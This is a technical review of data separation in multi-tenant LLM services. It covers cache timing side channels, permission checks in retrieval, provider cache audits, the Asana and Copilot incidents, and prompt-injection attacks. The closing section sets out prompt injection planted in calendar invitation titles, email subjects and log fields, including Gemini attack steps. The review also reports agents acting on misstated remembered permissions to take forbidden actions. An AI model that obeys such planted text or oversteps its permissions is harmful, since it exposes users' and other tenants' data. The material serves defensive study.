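In *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, Chu, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that separating every user's cache increased the time to first token by 2.3% to 8.9% on a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8.3% to 38.9% on a 70-billion-parameter one. In long conversations on larger models, the increase was 50% for a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model and 118% for DeepSeek-R1.

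Their alternative, SafeKV, keeps every new block private at first and shares it only if checks find no personal information. Pattern rules check the block first, then a small language model, and finally the main model in doubtful cases. These checks run in the background, so users don't wait for them. In the same conversations, SafeKV cut the delays to 12% and 34%. Across the workloads, it processed between 1.36 and 2.66 times as much text per second as full separation.

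The security result is weaker, because on average the attacker could still tell a sensitive hit from a miss in just under 6% of probing periods. The small model was about 97% accurate on ordinary personal details but only about 50% accurate on longer prompts where the sensitivity depended on context. The main model did much better on those prompts, but it receives a block only when the small model's confidence is low. The takeover memo might contain no personal details. Operators can add project names to the pattern rules, but only names they think of in advance.

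SafeKV also monitors for suspicious reuse and makes a block private again if it detects any. In a test with repeated probing, this reduced the attacker's success to the level of guessing. But Chu and colleagues describe the trigger in two incompatible ways, once as an unusual rise in the proportion of different users among the hits and once as a fall. Either way, the monitor reacts to a pattern of hits, and an attacker trying to confirm one account number may need only one hit.

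Pennas and colleagues built a system on vLLM that records who created each cache entry, flags a prefix when several users reuse it in a suspicious way, and stops further sharing from that point. It does not judge the content of entries. They report up to 70% more cache reuse and 30% lower latency than with separate caches for each user. The system should work well against attackers who rebuild a prompt step by step, because each step depends on the last. It seems less suited to stopping an attacker who guesses the complete prompt at once, because the first reuse could confirm the guess before the system flags anything.

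Their system also turns isolation off when it cannot distinguish the response times of hits and misses, for instance under heavy load. Abu Bakar's results suggest that this is risky, because even timings that overlap almost completely can differ slightly, and an attacker can exploit that difference with enough repeated probes. If the operator used a scheduler like SGLang's, a check on response times would also miss an attack like PROMPTPEEK, which relies on the order of the answers.

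For a company handling confidential documents, the extra speed of these systems doesn't seem worth the remaining leak, because sharing only a fixed system prompt gives much of the same benefit. Chu and colleagues also tested a server that did this and kept everything else separate. When all users had the same system prompt of about 8,000 tokens, this server was slightly faster than SafeKV, and it needs no classifier that could make a mistake. For short, unrelated requests, all the methods performed about the same. SafeKV did better in long conversations where different users' text overlapped.

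The measured slowdowns also come from separating individual users rather than whole customers. A supplier that gives each customer one salt should lose less speed, because that customer's staff can still reuse one another's cached work, but colleagues can then probe one another. The difference in speed depends on the traffic. Reuse between different users ranged from 9% to 63% in the three public datasets that Chu and colleagues examined, so a supplier would have to measure reuse in its own traffic.

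## Laboratory experiments on permission checks at query time

An ordinary search can return a file that the user is not allowed to read, even when caches are separate. Arceo and Narsing measured how often this happens with and without a permission check. They invented three tenants (finance, engineering and legal) and gave each one 100 synthetic documents of about 512 tokens, with some deliberate overlap in topics.

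The researchers ran the same tests in four configurations, which combined two choices. The search either applied a permission check, which they call gating, or ranked documents by relevance alone. The agent's loop of model and tool calls ran either in the user's client program or on the server. Each configuration received 300 authorised queries and 300 cross-tenant probes, such as a finance user's request for engineering documents.

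Without gating, 98% to 100% of the probes returned at least one forbidden chunk. With gating, none did, whether the client or the server ran the loop.

The ungated figure mostly shows that the search engine worked, because the probes asked for another tenant's documents and the shared index contained them. It does not estimate how often everyday questions leak. In a separate test with artificial embeddings that made different tenants' documents look very similar, ungated search leaked on 52% of queries.

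Taken alone, zero leaks in 300 probes is consistent with a true leak rate of up to about 1%, although a fixed filter rule makes occasional leaks unlikely. The test used freshly labelled documents and a mock login service, so it could not detect the failures a company is most likely to have, such as a file labelled with the wrong owner.

Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, also report no cross-tenant leakage after putting 50,000 documents, their vectors and their permissions into one PostgreSQL database, but the improvement was much smaller. The leakage rate fell from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries, according to *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on protecting RAG systems. That is a difference of two leaks, which could easily be chance. In both studies the researchers tested their own design, as nearly everyone in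 this field does. The survey gave only one of the 118 papers a good rating for independent evaluation.

Gating adds little delay. Arceo and Narsing put it at about 19 milliseconds, compared with 3 to 7 seconds for a model call. Contacting the authentication server took 14 milliseconds, looking up the tenant's store took 5, and evaluating the policy took less than 1. The outside model service's response times varied so much that the gated configurations were slightly faster on average in the end-to-end timings.

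### Where the check runs

With client-side control, zero leakage depends on the client calling the gated search. A user or malware that alters the client can skip that call, which returns the system to the configuration that leaked on every probe.

Arceo and Narsing's remedy is to run the whole loop on the server. This added about 3 seconds per request and roughly halved the number of requests the system could handle under heavy load. The 3-second figure is pessimistic because the test waited for complete answers instead of showing words as the model produced them.

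A supplier could probably get much of the benefit of running the loop on the server with less work. If every search the server offers checks permissions and takes the user's identity from a signed credential, an altered client can't avoid the check by skipping steps. Running the loop on the server still helps with tools and conversation history, which a client could otherwise mishandle.

Each configuration was also tested with 90 queries designed to manipulate the system into releasing another tenant's data, for instance by impersonating a role or asking for debugging output. Without gating, 72 of them (80%) leaked data under client-side control and 56 (62%) under server-side control. With gating, none did. The ungated rates are lower than those for plain requests, so the manipulative wording didn't help the attacker. It may have made the queries match the documents less well.

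The permission check in a gated search does not depend on how a query is worded. Nor does the gate in *Privacy Conductor (2026)*, which applies a policy that an accountable person wrote. Filters that infer permissions from language are less reliable. Liu and colleagues report that one AI-driven role filter scored 0.89 on a combined measure of misses and false alarms, while a simple static filter scored 0.93 to 0.94. In another study, enterprise confidentiality filters caught only 74% of what they should have when users left out the project's name.

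All 90 probes were typed queries, so the 0% result does not apply to instructions planted in a document, like those in the freight supplier's email.

### Filtering before or after the search

Post-filtering kept leakage at zero in Arceo and Narsing's tests, but it lost most of the useful results. They fetched five times as many chunks as they needed and then discarded the forbidden ones. Recall@5 is the share of the relevant chunks that appear in the five results the user receives. It fell as the collection grew:

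| Chunks in the collection | Recall@5 with post-filtering |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 |
| 50,000 | 0.002 |

At 50,000 chunks, the user would almost never receive the right passage, even though the index contained it and the user was allowed to read it. Databases that apply the filter during the search kept recall at 1.000 at every size.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose a user may read 1% of the chunks, and relevance is independent of permission. If the system fetches 25 chunks and then filters them, the chance that the user may read none of them is

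$$(1 - 0.01)^{25} \approx 0.78$$

About 78% of searches return nothing. The system would have to fetch about 300 chunks for a 95% chance of finding at least one permitted chunk, and 500 to find five on average.

The typical case is better than this because users usually have permission to read the files relevant to their questions. Finance staff, for example, mostly ask about finance and can read most of the finance files. The calculation applies to a user who asks about a subject found mainly in files they can't read. If fifty confidential board papers and one staff memo discuss a factory closure, the board papers can fill all 25 places. The assistant then tells the employee that it found nothing, and the employee may conclude that no memo exists.

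*Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) uses the same relationship in a cost model. The search must widen by the ratio of all vectors in an index to those the user may read, which is 100 in the example above. A separate index for each role avoids this but stores every shared document several times. In the paper's example with three roles, fully separate indexes took 1.5 times the original storage, while copying only selected groups of documents took 1.2 times. The paper also reports that one shared index with filtering is more efficient for users who may read most of the collection.

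Pre-filtering selects the permitted chunks first and compares the question with each of them, so the amount of computation depends on how many chunks the user may read. It works best when the user may read only a small share of the collection, which is when post-filtering works worst. *RACORN (2026)* found pre-filtering the fastest method when less than roughly half a percent of items pass the filter, provided that the system already has the list of permitted items. In a collection of a million chunks, that threshold is about 5,000 chunks to compare. For users with wider access, a third method checks permissions while the search moves through the index.

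Arceo and Narsing recommend pgvector, a PostgreSQL extension, as an option that filters during the search, but *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases (2026)* gives it as an example of filtering afterwards. An operator therefore cannot rely on a database's name to know which method it uses, but can test an installation with an account that is allowed to read very few documents. If the account can read fifty documents and a search for ten results returns only two, the filter probably runs after the search.

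Post-filtering also has security weaknesses. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which pipelines that filtered after retrieval exposed unauthorised text on 86.1% of queries. This figure probably differs from Arceo and Narsing's zero because the two studies count different events. The objection in the cited study is that unauthorised text reaches a learned component, such as a model that reorders the results, before the filter runs. Arceo and Narsing count only unauthorised text that gets through the filter.

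Results discarded by post-filtering can also leak. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control (2026)* describes attacks that recover hidden data from databases by measuring query times or studying the response, and it calls post-filtering "fundamentally flawed" for databases that support complex queries. The attacks targeted row-level and document-level security in databases, not RAG systems. But a similarity search also depends on the stored data in complicated ways, so suppliers with mutually hostile customers should take the warning seriously.

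### Three ways to know who may read a file

Any filter needs up-to-date permissions, but the files are usually held in a different system from the one that runs the search. In SharePoint, a file can inherit its permissions from a folder or a site, and a permission can name a group instead of a person, but a search index has no built-in support for either.

One solution is to copy the permissions into the index. In Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026), an ingestion program reads each document, works out its effective permissions and stores the permitted users and groups with each of the document's chunks. The search then returns only chunks whose list includes the user or one of the user's groups. The system identifies people by permanent ID numbers because names and email addresses change.

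This is fast because the search does not need to contact SharePoint, but the copy goes out of date. If a manager withdraws someone's access to a file, that person may still be able to get its contents from the assistant until the next ingestion, which could be almost a day later if the program runs every night. Microsoft suggests running it more often or triggering it whenever permissions change. But a single change to a folder can affect thousands of files, and the program has to update every chunk of each one.

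Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for building AI applications, adds a live check. According to AWS's *Document-level access controls*, Bedrock first filters SharePoint files using the permissions it copied during its last crawl, then checks with SharePoint whether the user can still open each remaining file. This second step is a form of post-filtering, but it should discard few files because the first step has already removed most of the forbidden ones. Revoking access typically takes effect within about two minutes. A newly shared file probably has to wait for the next crawl, since the live check can only remove files from the results.

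If the live check fails, for instance because a certificate has expired, Bedrock leaves the documents out and shows no error. That is the safe choice, but users and administrators may think the documents don't exist when the check has failed.

The same page includes the warning "ACL awareness is not authorization" (an ACL is an access control list). The company's application sends Bedrock an email address, and Bedrock filters documents for the person at that address without verifying who the user is. If the application sends the wrong address, it gets documents filtered for the wrong person.

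*Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's system for working out permissions from stored relationships, such as "this user belongs to this group" and "this group may view this folder". To decide whether a user may view a document, the system follows these relationships, through groups within groups if necessary. Removing someone from a group therefore changes the result for every file that depends on that group, without anyone having to rewrite a list for each file.

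Zanzibar also addresses a subtle timing problem. Suppose Alice removes Bob from a document, and Charlie then adds confidential text to it. A server with a slightly old copy of the permissions could show Bob the new text. Zanzibar prevents this in three steps:

1. When Charlie saves the text, the application asks Zanzibar whether he may edit the document, and Zanzibar returns a token that records the time.
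2. The application stores the token with the new version.
3. When Bob tries to open the document, the application sends the token, and Zanzibar must use permissions at least as recent as that time.

The token protects the new text, but Bob may not immediately lose access to text he could already read, because routine checks may use slightly old data to save time. A RAG system that copied this design would have to store a token with each chunk.

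Pang and colleagues report a typical delay of about 3 milliseconds for a routine permission check in Google's Zanzibar, which stores more than two trillion relationships. One search often needs tens or hundreds of checks. For pre-filtering, Zanzibar can also list everyone who may read a document and stream permission changes, which an operator could use to keep a search index current. OpenFGA's *What is Google Zanzibar?* describes an open-source implementation of the same pattern. A company that keeps its files in SharePoint would still have to copy SharePoint's permissions into such a system, and that copy can go out of date too.

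| Source of permissions | When withdrawn access takes effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Copied into the index | At the next ingestion | Old copies |
| Copied, then checked at the source | Typically within about two minutes | Relies on the application to identify the user |
| Computed from relationships | Usually within seconds | The system must hold every relevant relationship |

### Withdrawn access and deleted files

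An early study of Microsoft 365 Copilot showed that it can keep using a file's contents after the file is deleted. In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) deleted documents from SharePoint and kept asking Copilot the same question until its answer changed. After they deleted an ordinary document, Copilot went on using its contents for an average of 164 seconds. When they removed the information but kept the file, the average was 183 seconds. For false documents they had planted, the delays were 42 and 74 seconds respectively.

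RoyChowdhury and colleagues argue that the same delay could expose a file that its owner shared by mistake and quickly stopped sharing. Normally this does no harm if nobody opens the file in that time, but the index may have copied it. The argument is plausible, but the timings come from deletions, so they don't show how long a withdrawn permission stayed in effect. The timings also come from one service as it was in 2024.

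Copies outside the index matter more than a few minutes' delay in the index itself. *Always-On Agents (2026)*, a survey of agents with long-term memory, points out that a document's influence remains in cached prompts and summaries after the document is removed from an index. A semantic cache can likewise return an answer written before the user lost access. Arceo and Narsing add that a long conversation keeps text from earlier turns, and recommend checking authorisation again on every turn.

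Logs are another such copy. In *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each department its own model instance and document store. This stopped 92% of attacks in 55 tests. The remaining risks came from misconfigured credentials and from logging systems that the departments still shared.

Deletion can also leave traces in the index. *Ghost Echoes (2026)* found that every system it tested correctly left deleted records out of search results. An outsider who could only send queries could still tell from changes in the other results that a particular record had existed, but not what it contained. This leak matters most where a record's existence is sensitive, as with a patient's file at a clinic.

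An agent's memory creates a further problem if it stores permissions or policies as ordinary facts. *Revoked but Still Authoritative (2026)* examines agents that act on a company policy after the company has revoked it. The system has to check whether the policy is still valid when the agent reads it. Checking its source does not help, because the policy did come from the company.

*Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering (2026)* tested a filter that kept a remembered permission only if it cited someone with the authority to grant it. The filtered memory still authorised 149 of 2,772 forbidden requests (5.4%). Almost all of the records behind these errors named a real grantor but misstated what that person had allowed or whether the permission was still in force. In a sample of these cases, agents took the forbidden action in 58 of 60 trials, but never did so when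 given accurate records. An agent should therefore look up a permission each time it needs one rather than rely on a remembered approval.

### Whose identity a tool call carries

A check on document searches does not cover an agent's other tools. Kolhe (2026), in *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience*, lists several ways an agent can sign in to those tools. It can use credentials the user has delegated to it, its own service identity, or the identity of an employee who built and shared an automation.

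With delegated credentials, the tool receives a token that identifies the user, so it can apply that user's rights. A service identity gives every user the same access, so the surrounding software has to add its own check before each call. Shared automations are easy to overlook. If a director builds one that summarises personnel files and a clerk runs it, the automation may fetch the files with the director's rights.

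The software around the model has to supply the user's identity. If the model fills in the user's email address as a tool argument, a clerk can ask it to enter the director's address instead, and a service like Bedrock will return the director's documents.

Arceo and Narsing's server passes the user's authorisation along when it runs a tool, but it can't do this for tools that run on the user's own machine.

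Some tools and checks still need a powerful credential of their own. Bedrock's live check signs in to SharePoint with the application's certificate, not as the user. The certificate needs either full control of all sites or permission for selected sites. Permission for selected sites is the better choice, because anyone who stole the certificate could then reach only those sites.

### When several people see the answer

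Checking one user's rights is not enough when other people will read the answer. Kolhe retells an example from the OpenID Foundation in which a chief financial officer (CFO) uses her own credentials to connect an agent to a Slack channel. A junior analyst asks about the pay budget. The agent reads the executive salary files, which the CFO is allowed to see, and posts the answer to the whole channel.

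In this example, even checking the analyst's rights would not be enough if other members of the channel had fewer rights than the analyst. The safe rule is that everyone who will see the answer must have the right to read everything behind it. For an audience $V$ and a document $d$, the system may use $d$ only if

$$P(v,d) = \text{permit} \quad \text{for every } v \in V$$

Bhatt and colleagues proposed a recipient check in September 2025 that follows this rule and extends it to everyone who can read a jointly written document. When the assistant sends messages automatically, nobody can give consent, so it must leave out anything that any recipient is not allowed to read. They do not measure how many useful answers this would prevent.

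The agent could lose access to many files, because it can use no more than the reader with the fewest rights can open. If a contractor in the channel may read 5% of the company's files, the agent can use at most 5%. Small differences in permissions also add up. If each of 20 people in a channel can open any given file with a probability of 90%, independently of one another, all 20 can open only about 12% of the files, since $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$. Colleagues' permissions usually overlap more than that, so a team channel would lose less, but a company-wide channel might be left with little beyond documents every employee can read, such as the staff handbook.

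A search with 100 candidate documents and 20 readers can also require 2,000 checks, unless the system first works out which groups all the readers belong to. Kolhe, who works at the identity software company Okta, says a suitable engine can do this in milliseconds but gives no measurements.

*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) tested the audience rule on the memory of an agent that takes part in private and group conversations for its owner. The agent stores each fact with a list of the people who were present, and may use it later only if everyone in the current conversation is on that list. Across 10,000 synthetic conversation histories, none of 200,000 model prompts contained a forbidden fact when the rule was applied, compared with 82% without it.

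The rule also raised Recall@5 for permitted facts by 0.30, because forbidden facts no longer took up places in the results. This does not mean that the rule makes an agent more useful overall, because the score counts only facts that the whole audience may see. If one person present lacks permission for a fact, withholding it does not lower the score, even when everybody needs it.

Liu's rule lets the agent use a fact from a group chat that included Bob when it later talks to Bob alone. Giving each conversation its own memory would be simpler and would prevent leaks, but the agent could not reuse the fact in this way. The rule also covers summaries, which can easily spread restricted facts. If a summary combines two facts that the system cannot separate, only people entitled to both may see it. The owner can widen access to a particular item, but must do so explicitly.

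The system also has to identify everyone in the conversation. If it can't, Liu's agent uses only public information, so one unrecognised guest account in a channel would block all internal material. Membership also changes, and someone who joins a channel later may be able to scroll back to an answer that the agent posted for the earlier members. For sensitive questions, the agent could reply privately to the person who asked, and the system would then need to check only that person's permissions.

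## Audits and accidents in live multi-tenant services

Laboratory servers share caches because researchers set them up that way. In September and early October 2024, Gu, Li and colleagues tested whether 17 commercial services also shared caches (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, 2025). They controlled both the "victim" and "attacker" accounts, so they needed no real customer's prompts.

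### How the audit located a cache's boundary

For each service, the researchers collected two sets of response times:

1. The victim account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters between one and 25 times, to give the service a chance to cache it.
2. The attacker account sent a prompt with the same first 4,750 letters and a different ending, and the researchers recorded the time to first token.
3. For comparison, the attacker account sent an entirely new random prompt, and they timed that too.

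They gathered 250 timings of each kind in random order. The chance that two random prompts share even their first 15 letters is below $10^{-25}$, so the new prompts almost certainly missed the cache.

If the two accounts have no cache in common, both sets of timings come from the same distribution. The researchers checked this with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative curves:

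$$D = \max_t \left[ F_{\text{hit}}(t) - F_{\text{miss}}(t) \right]$$

Here $F(t)$ is the share of responses that have started by time $t$. Gu and colleagues accepted a result only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests. With 250 timings in each set, that requires the two values of $F(t)$ to differ by roughly 28 percentage points at some $t$. Network delays affect both sets alike, so they can hide a difference but are very unlikely to create one this large.

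The researchers varied the accounts to find out how widely the cache was shared. They began with one user in both roles, then used two users in the same organisation, then two users in different organisations. A gap that appears within an organisation but not between organisations suggests that each organisation has its own cache.

A negative result is less informative than a positive one because the audit can miss a cache. The test found no difference in response times for DeepSeek's service, even though the service reported cache hits in its responses. The audit's counts are therefore minimums for the services it covered.

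### What the audit found in 2024

Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight of the 17 providers and sharing across all users at seven: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. Anthropic, the eighth, shared caches only within an organisation, and OpenAI did the same for its chat model GPT-4o mini. Both companies had documented that boundary, which is good evidence that the test worked.

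At OpenAI and Azure, the sharing across all users affected an embedding model, the kind that document search relies on. But detection on these two services took 25 victim requests, and an indexing program would normally send each chunk only once. In further tests on three other services, the signal was strong for prompts above about 1,000 tokens and faded to nothing as they got shorter, so a 300-token chunk would have been a poor target.

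Cache hits were easier to detect with long prompts. The fastest responses were nearly all cache hits, so an attacker who acted only on those would rarely have been wrong but would have missed many hits. Gu and colleagues found no practical way to use this to recover unknown text, because they couldn't reliably detect one extra cached token. They considered the prompt-recovery attack of Song and colleagues unlikely to be a real-world threat at the time, partly because it ran on a local network. An attacker could more realistically use response times to confirm a guess about a document's text.

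The researchers told the providers in October 2024 and waited more than 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or updating their documentation, and OpenAI fixed its embedding cache before the paper came out. The figure of seven providers therefore describes autumn 2024, and it counts services with a weakness rather than leaks. The audit gives no evidence that anyone had exploited these weaknesses.

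### Where providers put the boundary now

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic moved from organisation-level caches to separate caches for each workspace, a division that a customer creates inside its organisation. The change covers Anthropic's API and a preview on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, but Claude models on Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI kept organisation-level caches. A company with separate workspaces for its legal and sales teams would lose the separation between their caches if it moved its application to Bedrock.

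OpenAI does not share caches between organisations or across regional processing boundaries. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, the default cache for Gemini models is not shared between projects. Gemini and Claude can therefore have different cache boundaries even when a customer buys both through Google.

Microsoft's *Prompt caching* says that in-memory caches are not shared between Azure subscriptions. It does not say whether the same is true of the extended caches that models newer than GPT-5.4 use by default. It probably is, but a customer with confidential prompts should ask Microsoft to confirm this, especially since customers cannot opt out of caching.

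vLLM, which companies can use to run their own models, turns prefix caching on by default and still separates users only when the optional salt is set. A supplier that keeps these defaults shares one cache among all its customers, as Gu and colleagues found at seven providers. vLLM's default block has grown from the 16 tokens used in the laboratory studies to 64, which makes free text even harder to guess but does not protect templated prompts.

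| Service | Who shares a cache | What the customer can change | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Anthropic's API | One workspace | Create more workspaces | Anthropic, May 2026 |
| Claude on Bedrock or Vertex AI | One organisation | Use separate organisations | Anthropic, May 2026 |
| OpenAI's API | One organisation, within a processing region | Set a cache key for each customer or user | OpenAI, November 2026 |
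| OpenAI models on Azure | One subscription | Use separate subscriptions | Microsoft, May 2026 |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | One project | Use separate projects or turn caching off | Google Cloud, October 2026 |
| vLLM on a company's own server | Everyone who uses the server | Set a salt on each request | vLLM, November 2026 |

Some hosted services also rely on the customer to set a cache salt. According to Weights & Biases' *Prefix caching*, requests with identical openings "may reuse cache on shared infrastructure" unless the customer sets one.

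Inside these boundaries, an attacker may not need to measure time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all report the number of cached tokens with each response, mainly so that customers can track their costs. An employee with an API key in the right workspace or organisation can send a guessed prompt and check the count to see whether it was cached. Heavy traffic, which blurred the timings in Abu Bakar's experiments, wouldn't hide the count.

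The services limit what such a guess can test. OpenAI and Microsoft cache nothing shorter than about 1,000 tokens, and Anthropic's minimum is between 1,024 and 4,096 tokens, depending on the model. An employee who knows an application's standing instructions can reach the minimum by including them. On OpenAI's newer models, a match normally has to run to the end of a message, so the employee would have to guess the whole message correctly.

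A supplier that sends every customer's requests through one account also needs to separate those customers itself. OpenAI suggests using a different `prompt_cache_key` for each customer or user, and says this helps prevent people from probing for one another's cache hits. For models before GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes the key mainly as a way to send similar requests to the same machine, so a supplier using an older model should test the separation before relying on it. The supplier's server, not the customer, should set the key, as with a salt.

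Even the most demanding version of Gu and colleagues' test, which used about 34 million prompt tokens, cost only \$1.69 to \$8.44 on the chat services they audited. *KV Cache Timing Side-Channel in Multi-Tenant LLMs* (obormot, 2026) gives instructions for customers who want to test a hosted service. A supplier could run such a test with two of its own accounts after each change of provider or gateway.

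### A permission check missing from one route

An audit of permission checks has to cover every route by which an agent can read a record. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested MemClaw, a commercial service they had built. It stores memories for groups of agents, called fleets, and one tenant can have several fleets. An agent at trust level 1 may write to its own fleet's memory, but it needs level 2 to read another fleet's.

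On 30 May 2026, a level-1 agent used a record's identifier to request it from another fleet, and MemClaw returned it. The service identified the agent correctly, but the code that fetched the record checked only that the agent and the record belonged to the same tenant, and ignored the agent's fleet and trust level.

The operators fixed the code the next day. The researchers then made 36 requests from level-1 agents for other fleets' records, and none succeeded. All 36 such requests from level-2 agents still succeeded, so the fix had not blocked everyone. MemClaw now returns "not found" for a forbidden request, which avoids confirming that the record exists.

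Zero successes in 36 attempts is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%. The inspected cause and its specific fix are stronger evidence than the 36 attempts. The evidence for the original fault is weaker, because it rests on the researchers' reading of the code and a few requests that nobody can now repeat. The paper also reports that a larger test returned 164 of 164 records, but that test used a key with permission to read the whole tenant, so it doesn't measure the fault.

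The researchers also searched for records outside an agent's scope, and 72 of 164 searches (44%) returned the record even though the request named the agent's own fleet as a filter. An application therefore could not rely on this filter to keep fleets apart. These searches also used the tenant-wide key, so they don't show that a restricted agent could have retrieved these records. Another experiment in the same study found no leaks in 80 searches by agents from other fleets, which is hard to reconcile with the 44%. All the tests took place within one tenant, so separation between customers remains untested.

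Other systems can easily omit the same check on identifiers. Suppose the finance employee's assistant excludes engineering files from her search results, but a colleague pastes a link to one into a chat. If the assistant can open the file by its identifier without checking her rights, the search filter does not protect it. Identifiers turn up in links, logs and references between records, so keeping them secret is a poor substitute for a permission check.

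A guarantee like Arceo and Narsing's covers only reads that pass through the check. A company therefore needs a list of every way its agents can read a record, including search, direct fetches, file downloads, exports, conversation history and cached answers. The simplest design puts the check in one layer that all of these routes must use. Otherwise each route needs its own test, in which the tester uses an account with few rights to request a record they know it is forbidden to read.

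### An AI connector that crossed customer boundaries

Asana, which sells project management software, had a more serious failure in 2025. On 1 May it launched a server that let outside AI applications query customers' project data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. It found a bug in the server on 4 June. Lyons reported in The Register that the server was down from 5 to 17 June.

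Asana notified customers that the bug "could have potentially exposed certain information from your Asana domain" to other users of the connector. UpGuard (2025), a security company, reports that no external attack caused the incident. According to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025), the data at risk included task details, comments and uploaded files, and Asana estimated that about 1,000 customers were affected.

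Asana's incident report did not explain the coding error. SANS's *NewsBites*, a security newsletter, attributes it to incomplete enforcement of access controls, which let users reach other customers' data of the types they were allowed to see. If that is right, Asana's connector applied the narrower permissions but failed to check the tenant, the reverse of MemClaw's fault.

The estimate of 1,000 customers describes possible exposure and doesn't establish how many companies' data another customer actually received. Mashable's *Asana bug in AI feature may have exposed data to other users* (2025) reports that Asana told customers about the bug on 16 June and advised them to check their logs and AI-generated output for information belonging to someone else. A stray file with another company's name on it is easy to spot, but a model may have included a fact from that company in a summary without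 indicating its source.

### Confidential mail in Copilot

The fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot in early 2026 involved a different kind of rule, one that restricts what the software may use rather than what a person may open. Companies can attach a sensitivity label such as "Confidential" to an email and set a data loss prevention policy that stops Copilot from processing mail with that label, while the email's author can still open it.

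Copilot Chat nevertheless summarised labelled emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft blamed "a code issue" in a notice quoted in Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026). TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that inboxes were unaffected, so, as at MemClaw, the rule worked on one route to the data and failed on another.

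Customers reported the problem on 21 January, but it may have begun earlier. A fix was rolling out by 10 February, and Microsoft later said it had reached customers worldwide.

Microsoft also said that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. That makes the fault much less serious than Asana's, where data could have reached another company. Intelligibberish fairly objects that this statement misses the purpose of the labels. A company may want its most sensitive mail kept out of Copilot because the user's permissions don't stop a planted instruction from using that mail.

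These two accidents are not enough to calculate a failure rate, which would also require knowing how many comparable services exist and how many faults went unnoticed or undisclosed. Public reports probably also under-represent cache leaks compared with permission failures. A user may notice another company's project in an answer, but a request that probes a cache looks like any other request, and the victim sees nothing unusual.

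A company can test whether its own label policy works. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Office365ITPros, 2026) describes asking Copilot Chat, after the fix, about an invented "Project Bunny" mentioned in a labelled email. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the content. An administrator who repeats this test should put a labelled message in every folder, because a test of the inbox alone would have passed throughout the incident.

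## Attack reports: document titles, calendar entries and log lines

At Asana and MemClaw, data crossed a boundary because the software skipped a check. Planted instructions like those in the freight supplier's email work even when every check runs. An employee might read that email before asking the assistant about it, but reports from 2025 and 2026 describe attacks through text that hardly anyone reads, such as the name a browser sends with its requests or the title of a bug report.

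### Why small fields are good entry points

Many of these fields have to accept text from strangers. Calendars need to accept invitations from other companies, and web servers are supposed to record requests they don't recognise. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists the parts of a security log that an attacker can fill in, including requested web addresses, domain names, usernames tried at login, and the User-Agent, a short text that a browser or other program sends to identify itself. The attacker doesn't need an account for any of these, since even a failed login can leave the attempted username in the log. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) adds that applications typically copy the input that caused an error into the error message. Any user can therefore write in the log by typing something the application can't handle.

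Agents read these fields without anyone choosing to open them. When an employee asks what is on their calendar this afternoon, the assistant fetches the title of a stranger's invitation along with the others. When an engineer asks why some customers can't log in, the assistant uses log lines that the engineer didn't select.

People rarely see all the text an agent reads, because a calendar's month view cuts off long titles and server logs are far too long to read through. Developers tend to treat titles and headers as labels, so they may not filter them or limit their length. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, accepted almost 14,800 characters in the headers of a connection request, according to Eye Security's *Log Poisoning in OpenClaw* (2026). That is enough for more than 2,000 words of instructions.

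Permission checks don't stop these attacks because the employee is allowed to read her own calendar and the engineer is allowed to read the company's logs. Tracking the origin of text would help, but this is harder for logs than for documents. The company's own server writes each log record, so a label on the whole record would mark it as trusted even though one field came from a stranger, which is why the label has to apply to the field. Because logs can contain such text, *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which describes a system for investigating intrusions, assumes that attackers have written part of any log the model reads.

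### Invitations to Gemini

The most detailed study of calendar attacks is by Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!* They attacked their own accounts on Google's Gemini assistants, which at the time ran on models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1.5 Pro. The attacker needed only the victim's email address:

1. The attacker sends an invitation with instructions in its title. An email subject or the name of a shared file can serve the same purpose.
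2. Google Calendar adds the event, in many cases before the victim has responded.
3. The victim asks the assistant about upcoming events, and the assistant loads the titles into its context.
4. The model follows the planted instructions, using the victim's permissions.

The second step depends on a Google Calendar setting that adds invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds. Google warns that the known-senders option may reveal to senders that they are not in the user's contacts, and Nassi and colleagues think this puts people off choosing it. That option also wouldn't stop invitations from a hostile colleague or a supplier's hijacked account.

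The evidence is strongest for invitation titles, which most of the demonstrations used. Two used email subjects, one to start a video call and the other to steal the subject of another email. The evidence for shared file names is unclear because the paper's text describes the first three scenarios as calendar attacks, while its summary table lists them under Google Docs.

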